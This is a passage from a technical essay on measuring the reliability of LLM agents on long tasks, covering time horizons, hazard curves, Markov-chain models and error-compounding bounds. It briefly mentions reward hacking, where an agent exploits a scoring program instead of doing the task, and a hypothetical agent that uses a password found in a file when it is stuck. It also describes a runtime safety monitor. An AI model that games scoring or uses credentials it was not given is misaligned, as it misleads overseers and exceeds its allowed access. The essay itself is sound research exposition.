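where s is a scale that all tasks share. If two runs are independent, both succeed with probability

p² = e^(−2Z × (t/s)^w) = e^(−Z × (2^(1/w) × t/s)^w)

Squaring p thus has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/w) times longer. This holds whatever the difficulty is, so it also holds for the average over tasks:

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/w) × t)

The curve for two successes is the single-run curve with every task length divided by 2^(1/w). If the hazard is constant (w = 1), the factor is 2, because two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total hazard as one run of a two-hour task. The factor is below 2 if the hazard rises during a task (w > 1), because one two-hour run is then riskier than two one-hour runs, and above 2 if the hazard falls (w < 1). For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time is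 60 minutes for w = 1, 85 minutes for w = 2 and 38 minutes for w = 0.6.

METR gives enough detail about GPT-5 for a rough estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the model's horizon on the older suite, it always succeeded at about a third, never at another third and sometimes at the rest. If it succeeds in half its runs on those remaining tasks, its single-run success rate is 50% and its pass^2 is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 42%. If the curve has a slope of 1, constant hazards would give a pass^2 of 33%. A pass^2 of 42% implies that the factor is 1.4 and w is about 2, so the hazard would be rising.

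*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same agreement between runs across METR's newer suite. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

This agreement matters to anyone who runs an agent on the same task more than once. In the GPT-5 example, an agent that has completed a task once has an 83% chance of completing it again, while one that has failed has only a 17% chance on a second attempt.

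### Rising or falling hazards in METR's data

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public datasets, which contain 170 and 228 tasks, with 155 tasks in both. Models count as frontier models if their 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes by Zhao's own fit. There are five in the older dataset and ten in the newer. The table gives 1/w for some of them. The hazard is constant if 1/w is 1, rising if it is below 1 and falling if it is above 1.

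| Model and dataset | Estimate of 1/w | 95% interval | 95% interval using only runs from different batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, older | 0.27 | 0.12–0.48 | 0.12–0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older | 0.45 | 0.21–0.80 | 0.16–0.79 |
| GPT-5, newer | 0.46 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.23–0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer | 0.36 | 0.21–0.56 | Too few runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer | 0.53 | 0.29–0.93 | 0.28–1.05 |
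| Claude 4 Opus, newer | 0.74 | 0.51–1.07 | 0.37–1.19 |

Zhao found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, since no model in either dataset has an interval entirely above 1. This doesn't rule out falling hazards, but the evidence suggests rising hazards for the five frontier models in the older dataset, whose intervals all lie entirely below 1. A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also points toward rising hazards. On the same data, the horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas constant hazards would make it four times shorter.

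The results from the newer dataset depend on whether the human times were measured or estimated. Nine of the ten frontier models have intervals below 1 when Zhao uses all tasks, but none does when Zhao uses only tasks on which METR timed people. Excluding the tasks with estimated times also removes most of the longest tasks, so it isn't clear whether the rise disappears because the estimates were wrong or because less evidence remains.

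The method rests on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together fail together because a server went down, their outcomes will match more often than those of independent runs, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compares runs from different batches, which started at least an hour apart. A direct check found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but it would usually miss a moderate amount.

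The mix of easy and hard tasks also has to be the same at every length, and METR must not have repeated hard tasks more often than easy ones. Random errors in the human times would probably push the estimates of 1/w up, which would hide a rising hazard. The estimator assumes a log-logistic curve. Zhao also fits the curve differently from METR and gets a horizon of 132 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in the older dataset, less than half of METR's figure. Zhao is the preprint's only author and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The shift follows from one line of algebra, as above, but nobody else seems to have checked the estimates.

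Even if all these assumptions hold, w describes the shape of the hazard within a task only if a two-hour task is like the first two hours of an eight-hour task. METR's tasks don't fit this assumption well, because they are meant to be coherent units that can't be split into independent parts, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Without the assumption, a w above 1 means only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows more than proportionally with the time it takes a human. Agents may make mistakes more often the longer they work, or longer tasks may be harder from the first minute. Telling these apart requires experiments that vary the length of one task, like those in the previous section.

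### Extrapolating to 99% reliability

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours. The table extrapolates from this horizon using Ord's constant hazard, a log-logistic curve with slope 0.8, and a Weibull curve with shape 0.6, all of which are plausible for METR's data.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 10 seconds | 6% |
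| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 21 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 23 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 18 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 6 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 20% |

For 99% reliability, the task length in minutes is 120 × (ln 0.99/ln 0.5) with the constant hazard, 120 × (1/99)^(1/0.8) with the log-logistic curve and 120 × (ln 0.99/ln 0.5)^(1/0.6) with the Weibull. All three curves are set to 50% reliability at two hours. The longest and shortest task lengths they give differ by a factor of two at 80% reliability, 17 at 99% and nearly 80 at 99.9%.

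The most pessimistic curve depends on task length. The Weibull gives the shortest task that the agent can do with 99% reliability, but the constant hazard gives the lowest success rate on an eight-hour task. An analyst who wants a pessimistic estimate therefore has to use the Weibull for tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and the constant hazard for longer ones. Even that estimate is not a bound, because the true curve may lie below all three.

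Models occasionally fail at trivial tasks, so METR tried a curve that can't rise above 99.5%, a ceiling loosely based on research on human error. Adding that ceiling to the log-logistic curve above cuts the 99% horizon from 23 seconds to about 10 and leaves no 99.9% horizon. On METR's data, the versions with and without the ceiling predicted held-out results about equally well.

Ord and Hamilton concluded that the data aren't enough to determine which curve is right in the tails. In Ord's comparison, the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under METR's curve. This gap is larger than the one in the table because the fitted curves had different slopes. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. This agrees with the earlier rule that n successes in a row put the failure rate below 3/n, which is 1% for 300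 tasks. The measurement would also require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

Even the 80% horizon depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a model from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. Under this model, an 80% horizon can mean the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates the first at 21.1 minutes and the second at 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate is 15 minutes. A user who doesn't select tasks by difficulty needs the second figure, which is much lower because hard tasks reduce the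 average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

Moss first argued that METR reports the figure for average tasks and so overstates what agents can do reliably. Researchers who work with METR replied that its curve is fitted to all tasks of each length, so it should already come close to the figure for random tasks. Moss then accepted that the original description was wrong, but not that METR's number was right. Another statistician's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, partly because it treated the guessed human times separately. The same data can therefore support an 80% horizon well above METR's or far below it.

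Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all models, which predicted held-out results better on all 12 scores they used. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is then a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve mostly changes the results for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and has little effect on those for the strongest models. The curve could become flat or steep again beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours.

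In an October 2026 preprint that Zhao discusses, Mahendrakar argues that the constant hazard, the step-by-step hazard and the log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. Which account is right hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons, but it affects every forecast at high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators attempt each task repeatedly and publish the distribution of per-task success rates as well as a single horizon. An operator could then see how many tasks the agent completes every time, which is closer to what a reliability target requires than any extrapolated curve.

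### Task success and harmful actions

None of these rates directly measures how often agents take harmful actions, because a run can fail its task without causing harm or cause harm while completing it.

METR checks its runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task, and reviewers re-score runs where necessary. If they change a run's score to a failure, it would look the same in the curve as an honest attempt that failed.

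Suppose two agents have the same two-hour horizon, success curve, pass^2 and fitted hazard per human-minute. When one can't finish a task, it stops and reports the problem, while the other tries a password it found in a file. An operator could not tell from these measures, even if they were estimated perfectly, which agent to trust with a payment account.

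## Fitting a Markov chain with absorbing states

A Markov chain includes details that a success curve omits, such as a run's current condition, whether it recovers from mistakes, and how it ends. The analyst sorts the steps of logged runs into states, counts the moves between them, and uses the counts to calculate how a run of any length is likely to end. The calculation is exact, but it relies on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one, which is doubtful for an LLM agent.

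### From single steps to the end of a run

States that aren't absorbing, such as filling in a form, are called transient. The matrix Q gives the probability of moving in one step from each transient state to each transient state, including itself, and R gives the probability of moving to each absorbing state. Each transient state's row in Q and its row in R together add up to 1.

Q² gives the chance of being in each transient state after two steps, Q³ after three, and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of steps that a run spends in each transient state before it ends:

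N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^(−1)

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting step, and N is called the fundamental matrix. Each row of N adds up to the average length of a run that starts in that row's state. The product NR gives the chance of ending in each absorbing state, because it multiplies the average time spent in each transient state by the chance per step of moving from there to that absorbing state. Within a budget of T steps, these chances are (I − Q^T)NR. If there is only one transient state, N is 1/h and NR reduces to e/h, the earlier formula for the risk of an out-of-scope effect with no budget limit.

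### A model with recovery

Wang and colleagues use a chain with three states: clean, containing an undetected error, and failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A run with an error returns to the clean state with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise carries the error into the next step. A clean run can't fail directly, and failure is the only absorbing state. Working out N for this chain gives the average number of steps from a clean start to failure:

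(q + r + b) / (q × b)

Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration, so the figures below describe the model and not any real agent.

| Recovery rate per step (r) | Share of errors that lead to failure | Average steps to failure | No failure in 100 steps | No failure in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 53 | 11% | Practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 187 | 59% | 0.4% |
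| 0.5 | 9% | 387 | 77% | 7.5% |

With r = 0.2, a run goes about 33 steps on average without an error, then spends 4 steps with one. One error in five leads to failure, so a run lasts five such cycles on average, or 187 steps. The average is a poor guide to a safe step budget, though. With r = 0.5, runs last 387 steps on average, but 23% fail within the first 100 steps and half fail by about step 270.

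Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate, r, partly because they varied r and held the other two rates, q and b, fixed. Starting from r = 0.2, doubling r raises average survival to 320 steps, but halving q raises it to 353 and halving b raises it to 340. They also can't estimate r from their 95 annotated runs, because all of those runs failed.

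In this model every run eventually fails. To make the ending uncertain, suppose that a clean run completes its task with probability 2% per step, and that a run with an undetected error can't complete until it recovers. With r = 0.2 the chain is:

| From | To clean | To undetected error | To completed | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Undetected error | 20% | 75% | 0% | 5% |

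The first two numeric columns are Q and the last two are R. The first row of N is 38.5 and 4.6, so a run that starts clean spends on average 38.5 steps clean and 4.6 steps with an undetected error. Its chance of failing is 4.6 × 5%, or 23%, and its chance of completing is 38.5 × 2%, or 77%. With no recovery (r = 0), the chance of failing would be 60%, and with r = 0.5 it would be 12%.

The chain also limits how the hazard can change during a run. In the version without completion and with r = 0.2, the hazard is zero at the first step, rises to 0.55% within about 15 steps and stays there. Any fitted chain of this kind levels off similarly, at a rate set by the largest eigenvalue of Q. After the early steps, the chain therefore forecasts a constant rate, as the baseline does. If an agent's context fills up at step 500 and its errors double, no chain fitted to 50-step runs will predict it.

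### Building the chain from logs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a chain with two absorbing states, success and fatal failure, to logged runs. It first describes each step by a list of numbers. These can encode the type of tool, any error code and whether the step was a retry, or they can come from a language model that encodes the agent's written reasoning. It then groups similar steps into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separates the steps best, and treats each cluster as a state. Runs in the same state may still have different chances of ending badly, because the program groups steps by similarity and not by how runs end.

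Next it counts the moves between states and turns the counts into probabilities, with a correction for moves that never occurred. It then uses two tests to decide whether to accept the chain. The first checks whether the last two states predict the next state better than the last one alone, using the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit to the data and penalizes each extra parameter. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts.

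When the log is small, the first test favours the memoryless chain almost regardless of the data. With eight transient states, the chain has 72 free probabilities and the version with a longer memory has 576. The test selects the longer memory only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts the log, by more than 504. Thirty runs of ten steps contain 300 moves with ten possible outcomes each, so a model that predicted every move perfectly would gain at most 300 × ln 10, or about 691. The test also looks only one step further back, so it can miss the effect of an event thirty steps ago.

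The second test accepted the memoryless chain on all 15 simulated logs in which the next state depended on the last two states, while the first test rejected it on all 15. The second test also uses only successful runs, so it ignores when failures happen, and the timing of failures matters more for a risk estimate.

TraceToChain calculates an interval for each probability in two ways, with a Bayesian formula and by refitting the chain to resampled runs. In the paper's examples, a typical 95% interval for a transition probability is about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest is 34.

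In the main validation, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks from a known chain that imitates patterns in MAST, a public collection of failures of multi-agent systems. They added noise to the features, cut off about 5% of the runs early, fitted a new chain to half of the runs and compared it with the other half. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps, up to 50, was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. The timing of successes passed the test for all seven frameworks.

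These results show only that the program can recover a chain from data that a chain produced. The paper acknowledges this and leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (software tasks) and τ-bench (customer-service tasks) for later, because those runs first need stable definitions of a step's features. The recovery test is also too coarse to confirm a 1% risk of harm, because with 200 held-out runs, chance alone often produces gaps of about five percentage points.

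Two sets of figures in the paper also suggest that the estimated success rate depends heavily on how the chain is built. In one chain for ReAct, a common agent design, the probabilities of exiting to success and to failure imply that between 29% and 51% of runs eventually succeed. In another chain, which has different states, the figure is 5.8%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

### Probabilities for events nobody saw

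If no run moved from a state to failure, the plain count gives that move a probability of zero, and the chain treats it as impossible. TraceToChain avoids this with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of every possible outcome. Suppose an eight-state model contains a state that runs visited 100 times without a failure. There are ten possible outcomes, the eight transient states plus success and failure, so the estimated failure rate is

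(0 + 1) / (100 + 10) = 1/110, or 0.91% per visit

If all eight states have the same counts and failure is the only way a run can end, this rate gives a 60% chance of failure within 100 steps, even though the data contain no failures.

The effect remains when runs can complete. Suppose each of the eight states has 100 visits, two completions and no failures. The log then contains 16 completed runs. Smoothing adds eight imaginary failures and eight imaginary completions, and the chain reports an eventual failure rate of 8/32, or 25%. With smaller constants in place of 1, the result changes completely:

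| Imaginary observations of each outcome | Failure rate per visit | Runs that eventually fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.91% | 25% |

Every row uses the same data, and each figure depends mostly on the constant. Dividing the same log into more states increases the constant's influence, because each new state adds its own imaginary failure.

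Smoothing can understate risk as well as overstate it. If runs entered a rare state ten times and failed every time, the smoothed estimate of the failure probability is 11/20, or 55%, because the rule also adds imaginary successes and recoveries. A sensible precaution is to calculate the long-run risk with several smoothing constants and check how much of it comes from paths that include moves never observed in the data.

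### What a guarantee on a learned chain covers

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) monitors a running agent with a learned Markov chain. An expert writes down yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a household robot is in the kitchen, whether the stove is on, and whether the robot has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The program smooths only the transitions that the expert considers possible. This prevents a crashed car from reaching its destination in the model, but it makes the result depend on the expert's judgment of what is possible. At each step, the program calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

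In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Halting the agent whenever a monitor predicted less than a 90% chance of staying safe cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but also cut completions to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the prompt at the same threshold instead cut unsafe runs to 14.1%, while the agent still completed 47.7% of its tasks.

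The monitor's probabilities are harder to trust. Wang and Wei also tested it on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use an LLM, and measured false alarms in scenarios that stayed safe. With a threshold of 30% it raised none, but at 50% it flagged 75% of the safe scenarios, and at 70% it flagged all of them. The chains came from scenarios designed to lead to violations, which probably made ordinary driving look riskier than it is.

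The method's guarantee limits the error from having too few runs. If the log contains enough visits to every state, then with 95% confidence the probability calculated from the learned chain is within ten percentage points of the true chain's. The number of visits needed grows with the square of a factor B, which measures how strongly an error in one transition probability affects the long-run result. B was between 1 and 481 for the household tasks. For driving it was 10 to 100 million, because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of time steps and tiny errors in the chance of leaving it add up.

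Wang and Wei put the number of runs required for the household tasks at 530 to about 100,000. The upper figure looks low, since by their formula a B of 481 would require more than ten million visits to each state. For driving, they dropped the smoothing and used a narrower guarantee that requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so, as they acknowledge, the guarantee applies to none of the chains they tested.

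Even with enough runs, a margin of ten percentage points is too wide to be of much use in estimating a harm that occurs in 1% of runs. Narrowing it to 0.1 points would take about 10,000 times as much data. The proof also assumes that the agent follows a fixed chain over the chosen states. Wang and Wei note that the guarantee doesn't cover the error from states that leave out relevant history.

### A fixed chance of success per try

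A result about programs that an LLM writes and a verifier checks depends entirely on the same assumption. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats), and solving the resulting logical formulas. Each try passes the current stage with probability δ, and otherwise the LLM tries that stage again. The only absorbing state is a verified program.

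A stage takes 1/δ tries on average, so the four-stage process takes 4/δ on average. If half of all tries succeed (δ = 0.5), the average is eight tries, and 36% of processes would take more than that, so 4/δ is not the worst-case ceiling for planning that the paper presents it as. A limit of 16 tries would let about 99% of processes finish. The paper also gives 4/δ − 3 as an exact result for the chain, which can't be right for four stages in a row, because an LLM that never fails would then need only one try instead of four.

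The paper reports more than 90,000 trials, all of which reached verification in about the predicted number of tries. These trials were simulations that drew the number of tries at each stage from the distribution the theory assumes, so they check the arithmetic but not whether LLMs follow that distribution.

If δ differs between programs, the formula underestimates the average number of tries. Suppose δ is 0.9 for half the programs and 0.1 for the other half. Using the average δ of 0.5, the formula predicts eight tries, but the true average is 22. If the LLM can't verify some programs at all, δ is zero for them and the loop never ends. Dantas and colleagues recognize that δ can drift and suggest monitoring the success rate and resetting the context when the rate falls too low.

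They defend the memoryless assumption by arguing that each step of an LLM's reasoning depends only on the step before it. But an LLM that retries a proof usually has its failed attempts in its context, so its chance of success can change from one try to the next. The failed attempts may help it, or they may mislead it, as with the coding agent whose edits succeeded less often after a failed edit.

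### Testing for hidden history

Any state that records less than an agent's whole context groups different histories together. The resulting chain is still memoryless if all the histories in a state have the same transition probabilities to the other states, a condition called lumpability. We can't assume in advance that an LLM agent meets this condition.

In the three-state model, an analyst would probably merge the clean state with the undetected-error state, because ordinary logs don't show undetected errors. The merged chain can greatly overestimate how many long runs survive. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), about 5.5% of runs fail in a ten-step test, or 0.55% per step. At that rate, the merged chain predicts that 57% of runs will survive 100 steps. Only 11% do, because by then most runs have picked up an error, and in the ten-step test errors rarely had time to cause a failure.

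The timing of failures would have revealed the problem. Of 1,000 test runs, about 14 would fail in the first five steps and 41 in the next five, whereas the merged chain predicts about 27 in each period. An analyst should therefore compare observed and predicted times for every kind of ending, including harm, not just for success.

Another test groups the visits to a state by a variable that the state leaves out, such as the step number, the type of task or whether a tool returned an error earlier in the run. Suppose runs visited a state 400 times and failed 8 times. If 7 of the failures came from the 100 visits by runs with an earlier tool error, the failure rate is 7% for those runs and 0.3% for the others, and the state needs to be split. The test can only use variables that are in the log. Each split also leaves fewer visits per state, which makes the smoothing problem worse.

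*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a third test, which uses repeated runs of the same task. A single chain gives every run the same chance of success, so if pass^2 is higher than the square of that chance, the runs differ in ways the states don't capture. A single chain seems to fail this test for GPT-5, since it would predict a pass^2 of 25% and the earlier estimate was roughly 42%. Fitting a separate chain to each type of task would remove part of the gap, if there are enough runs of each.

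The most direct test is to fit the chain to short runs of a real agent and compare its predictions with the outcomes of longer runs. If a chain fitted to 20-step runs can't predict what happens by step 80, we have no reason to trust its forecast for step 1,000.

### Ranges and worst cases

A chain's single answer hides all of this uncertainty. An interval Markov chain replaces each transition probability with a range and calculates the lowest and highest long-run risk that any values within the ranges allow. Take the chain with a 2% completion rate, and suppose the data only show that q is between 0.02 and 0.04, b between 0.03 and 0.08, and r between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance of failure is

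qb / (qb + 0.02 × (r + b))

It is highest when q and b are high and r is low. The resulting range is 8% to 47%, compared with the single estimate of 23%.

For events that never occurred, the range can be too wide to be useful. In the eight-state example, each state had 100 visits, two completions and no failures. At 95% confidence, the failure rate per visit could be as high as 3.0% and the completion rate as low as 0.36%. If every state had those rates, 89% of runs would fail. Ignoring the states and counting only the 16 completed runs gives a much tighter upper limit of 17% on the share of runs that fail.

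An interval chain's upper limit also holds for an agent with memory, as long as the true chance of each move stays within its range whatever happened earlier in the run. Ranges based on pooled counts don't guarantee this, because they describe the average over all histories. In the travel example, a large log would give a narrow range around 1.2% for the chance of a second payment, even though that chance was 60% after a timeout.

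A Markov decision process lists the actions the agent could take in each state and gives probabilities only for how the environment responds, so the agent's choices don't have to be estimated. A model checker such as Storm or PRISM then finds the choices that make harm most likely. The agent doesn't have to be memoryless, because no strategy that uses the history can make harm more likely than the worst strategy that looks only at the current state (and, if there is a budget, the number of steps left). The environment's responses must still depend only on the state and the action.

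In the travel example, the seller misses half of all duplicate payments. If the harness allows two payments per booking, an agent that always pays twice would cause an uncaught double payment in 50% of runs. This is a worst case, not a forecast. The earlier estimate of 0.6% is much lower only because the agent rarely pays twice, and a new model version could change that.

Suppose the harness refuses a second payment unless the seller's status page reports that the first one failed, and the page is wrong 1% of the time. If the agent can check the page only once, the worst case is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, whatever is in the agent's context. If it can check ten times and the page's mistakes are independent, the worst case is 4.8%. With no limit on checks, the worst case is 50% again, because an agent that keeps checking will eventually get the wrong answer.

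## Turning step failure rates into a bound on a whole run

A worst-case calculation over a Markov model still needs a list of states. Two simpler methods bound the chance of a failure somewhere in a run without listing states or assuming that steps are independent. One adds up the failure rates at each step number. The other uses a cap on the per-step failure rate that holds whatever the agent has done so far.

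### Adding up the hazards

The hazard λ_t is an average over all the runs that reach step t without a failure. For the first failure to happen at step t, a run has to survive t − 1 steps and then fail, which has probability S(t − 1) × λ_t. This is at most λ_t, because S(t − 1) is at most 1. A run has only one first failure, so adding up the steps gives

1 − S(T) ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T

This is a form of the union bound, and it holds however the steps affect each other. It also holds if λ_t is replaced by the share of all runs in which step t goes wrong, including runs that have already failed, because the sum still counts every failed run at least once. Counting only first failures gives a tighter bound. In the software-engineering runs with a 3.0% error rate after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, the chance of an error within ten steps is 26%, while the hazards add up to 30% and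 the shares of wrong steps add up to 45%.

The bound becomes too loose to be useful in long runs. At a failure rate of 0.1% per step, the sum reaches 100% at step 1,000, although a run with that constant hazard still has a 37% chance of having had no failure by then.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sum to an agent with three layers of protection. One layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks whether the surroundings permit it, and the last monitors its execution. If the layers hold with probability 99%, 98% and 97%, all three hold with probability at least 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2, or 94%.

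They also give a sharper version that adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together, but it isn't a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers fail together in 1% of runs and never fail otherwise. The true chance that all three hold is 99%, but the formula gives 97% plus three times 1%, or 100%. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound, which here is exactly 99%.

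The sum needs a hazard for every step number up to T. These hazards can come from different tests, for example many short runs for the first 100 steps and fewer long runs for the rest. But the analyst has to measure the hazards in each stretch on histories like those that real runs have when they reach it.

### A cap that holds for every history

Suppose that after any history the agent could reach, the chance that the next step fails is at most λ. A run that has survived t − 1 steps then survives step t with probability at least 1 − λ, whatever happened before. So S(t) is at least (1 − λ) × S(t − 1), and applying this T times gives

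1 − S(T) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^T

This upper limit looks like the baseline formula but doesn't require independence. It does require a cap on each step's failure rate that holds whatever happened earlier in the run, which is harder to get than an average rate. In the travel example, the cap on the risk of a second payment must be at least 60%, the rate after a timeout, even though the average is 1.2%.

Testing gives average failure rates over the histories that occurred. It can't establish a cap on the failure rate when there are 10^43 possible trajectories. The worst one may not appear in any log, so the cap has to come from how the system is built.

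Suppose an agent tidies a company's files, and the harness turns every delete command into a move to a backup store. The store loses a file at most once in 100,000 moves, a rate its engineers can measure without running the agent. If the agent can delete at most one file per step, the chance that it permanently destroys a file within 1,000 steps is at most 1%. This bound holds even if the agent is confused, an attacker misleads it, or a newer model replaces it.

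The cap fails if the agent has another way to delete files, such as a command line that the harness doesn't intercept, or if it can empty the store. It also fails if one command can delete a whole folder, because the exposure is then the number of files. An engineer can check the code and permissions for these gaps. Nobody has a comparable way to cap the chance that an agent misreads a request, so such caps are better suited to limiting harm than task failure.

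### When early steps stand in for late ones

Suppose an analyst makes 1,000 test runs of 500 steps each, and 49 of them fail. That is a hazard of about 0.0001 per step. If the hazard stays the same, 9.5% of runs will fail within 1,000 steps. But if it rises to 0.001 after step 500, the true figure is

1 − 0.9999^500 × 0.999^500 = 42%

More runs of 500 steps would make the 9.5% estimate more precise, but would not move it closer to 42%. Hazards do rise in some tests. In the chain-following task, one model's failure rate per link rose from about 1.8% to 21%.

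| Calculation | Failure within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Early hazard assumed for the whole run | 9.5% |
| True figure | 42% |
| Sum of the true hazards | 55% |
| Cap of 0.001 at every step | 63% |

Both bounds hold here only because they use the late hazard. If the analyst knows nothing about steps 501 to 1,000, the only safe upper bound on the failure probability for those steps is 100%. One remedy is to split the job into two runs of 500 steps, each with a fresh context. The sum bound is then 2 × 4.9% = 9.8%, provided the second run starts from situations like those in the tests.

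### How one mistake leads to others

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Suppose that the program disagrees with the expert on an average share ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the program's errors can compound over a run of T steps. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the program's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, a bound that grows with the square of the run's length.

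One factor of T comes from the sum bound, by which the chance that the program departs from the expert somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. The other comes from the errors that can follow. After departing, the program may be in situations that the expert never demonstrated, and ε doesn't measure how it behaves there. It could go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the bound is ten mistakes per run. A program whose first mistake makes every later step a mistake too averages 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. A program that recovers immediately averages 0.1 in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

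*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how correction makes the gap grow in proportion to T again. The analyst now measures ε as the error rate in the situations that the program itself gets into. If a mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over right afterwards, the gap is at most uTε.

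The proof starts with a run in which the expert takes every step. The program then takes over the steps one at a time, from first to last. Each takeover raises the expected number of mistakes by at most u times the chance that the program and expert disagree at that step, so the total increase over T steps is at most uTε. If u is 3 and ε is still 0.1%, the bound for 100 steps falls from ten mistakes to 0.3. If even the expert can't repair a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

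Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger, to get a low ε in the situations the program itself reaches. It runs the current program, asks the expert for the right action in each situation, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. The number of rounds it needs grows nearly in proportion to T.

An agent test that gives the agent a person's correct history and scores only the next step has the same flaw as plain copying, because it measures ε only on the expert's runs. This error rate can bound the chance that the agent leaves the expert's path, but it doesn't measure what the agent does afterwards.

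### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The T² bound is the worst case for a given ε, but ε also depends on how the program learned. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed programs that learn by minimizing the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models, which penalizes a program for giving the expert's action a low probability. They found that the quadratic dependence on T disappears when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one of the candidate programs behaves exactly like the expert, and the program uses the same parameters at every step.

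With probability 1 − δ, the reward that the program loses compared with the expert is then at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, M is the number of candidate programs and n is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 0.85% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the horizon T, so the loss grows linearly with T, not with T².

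The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. If a program and an expert are both deterministic, they follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whether the program or the expert is acting. Training the program to match the expert on the expert's runs therefore limits that chance in both cases.

The penalty can return if any of the conditions fails. With separate parameters for each step, the loss can again grow with T². If the expert chooses at random among several actions, the guaranteed loss still grows only in proportion to T, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Keeping it below a fixed level can then require a number of demonstrations that grows with T², unless no single action changes the expected outcome by much. If no candidate matches the expert, more demonstrations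 can't remove the remaining approximation error, and in the worst case its effect also grows with T².

In the experiments, programs that learned to control a simulated walker or play an Atari game did not lose more reward as runs got longer, but programs that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute the decline on longer sequences to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle them.

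Nobody can check these conditions for an LLM agent on a live website. The people whose text and actions the agent learned from behave differently from each other, and the website may present situations that none of them met. The theorem is a reason not to assume that errors must compound quadratically, but it doesn't give a number for a particular agent.

### Must errors grow exponentially with length?

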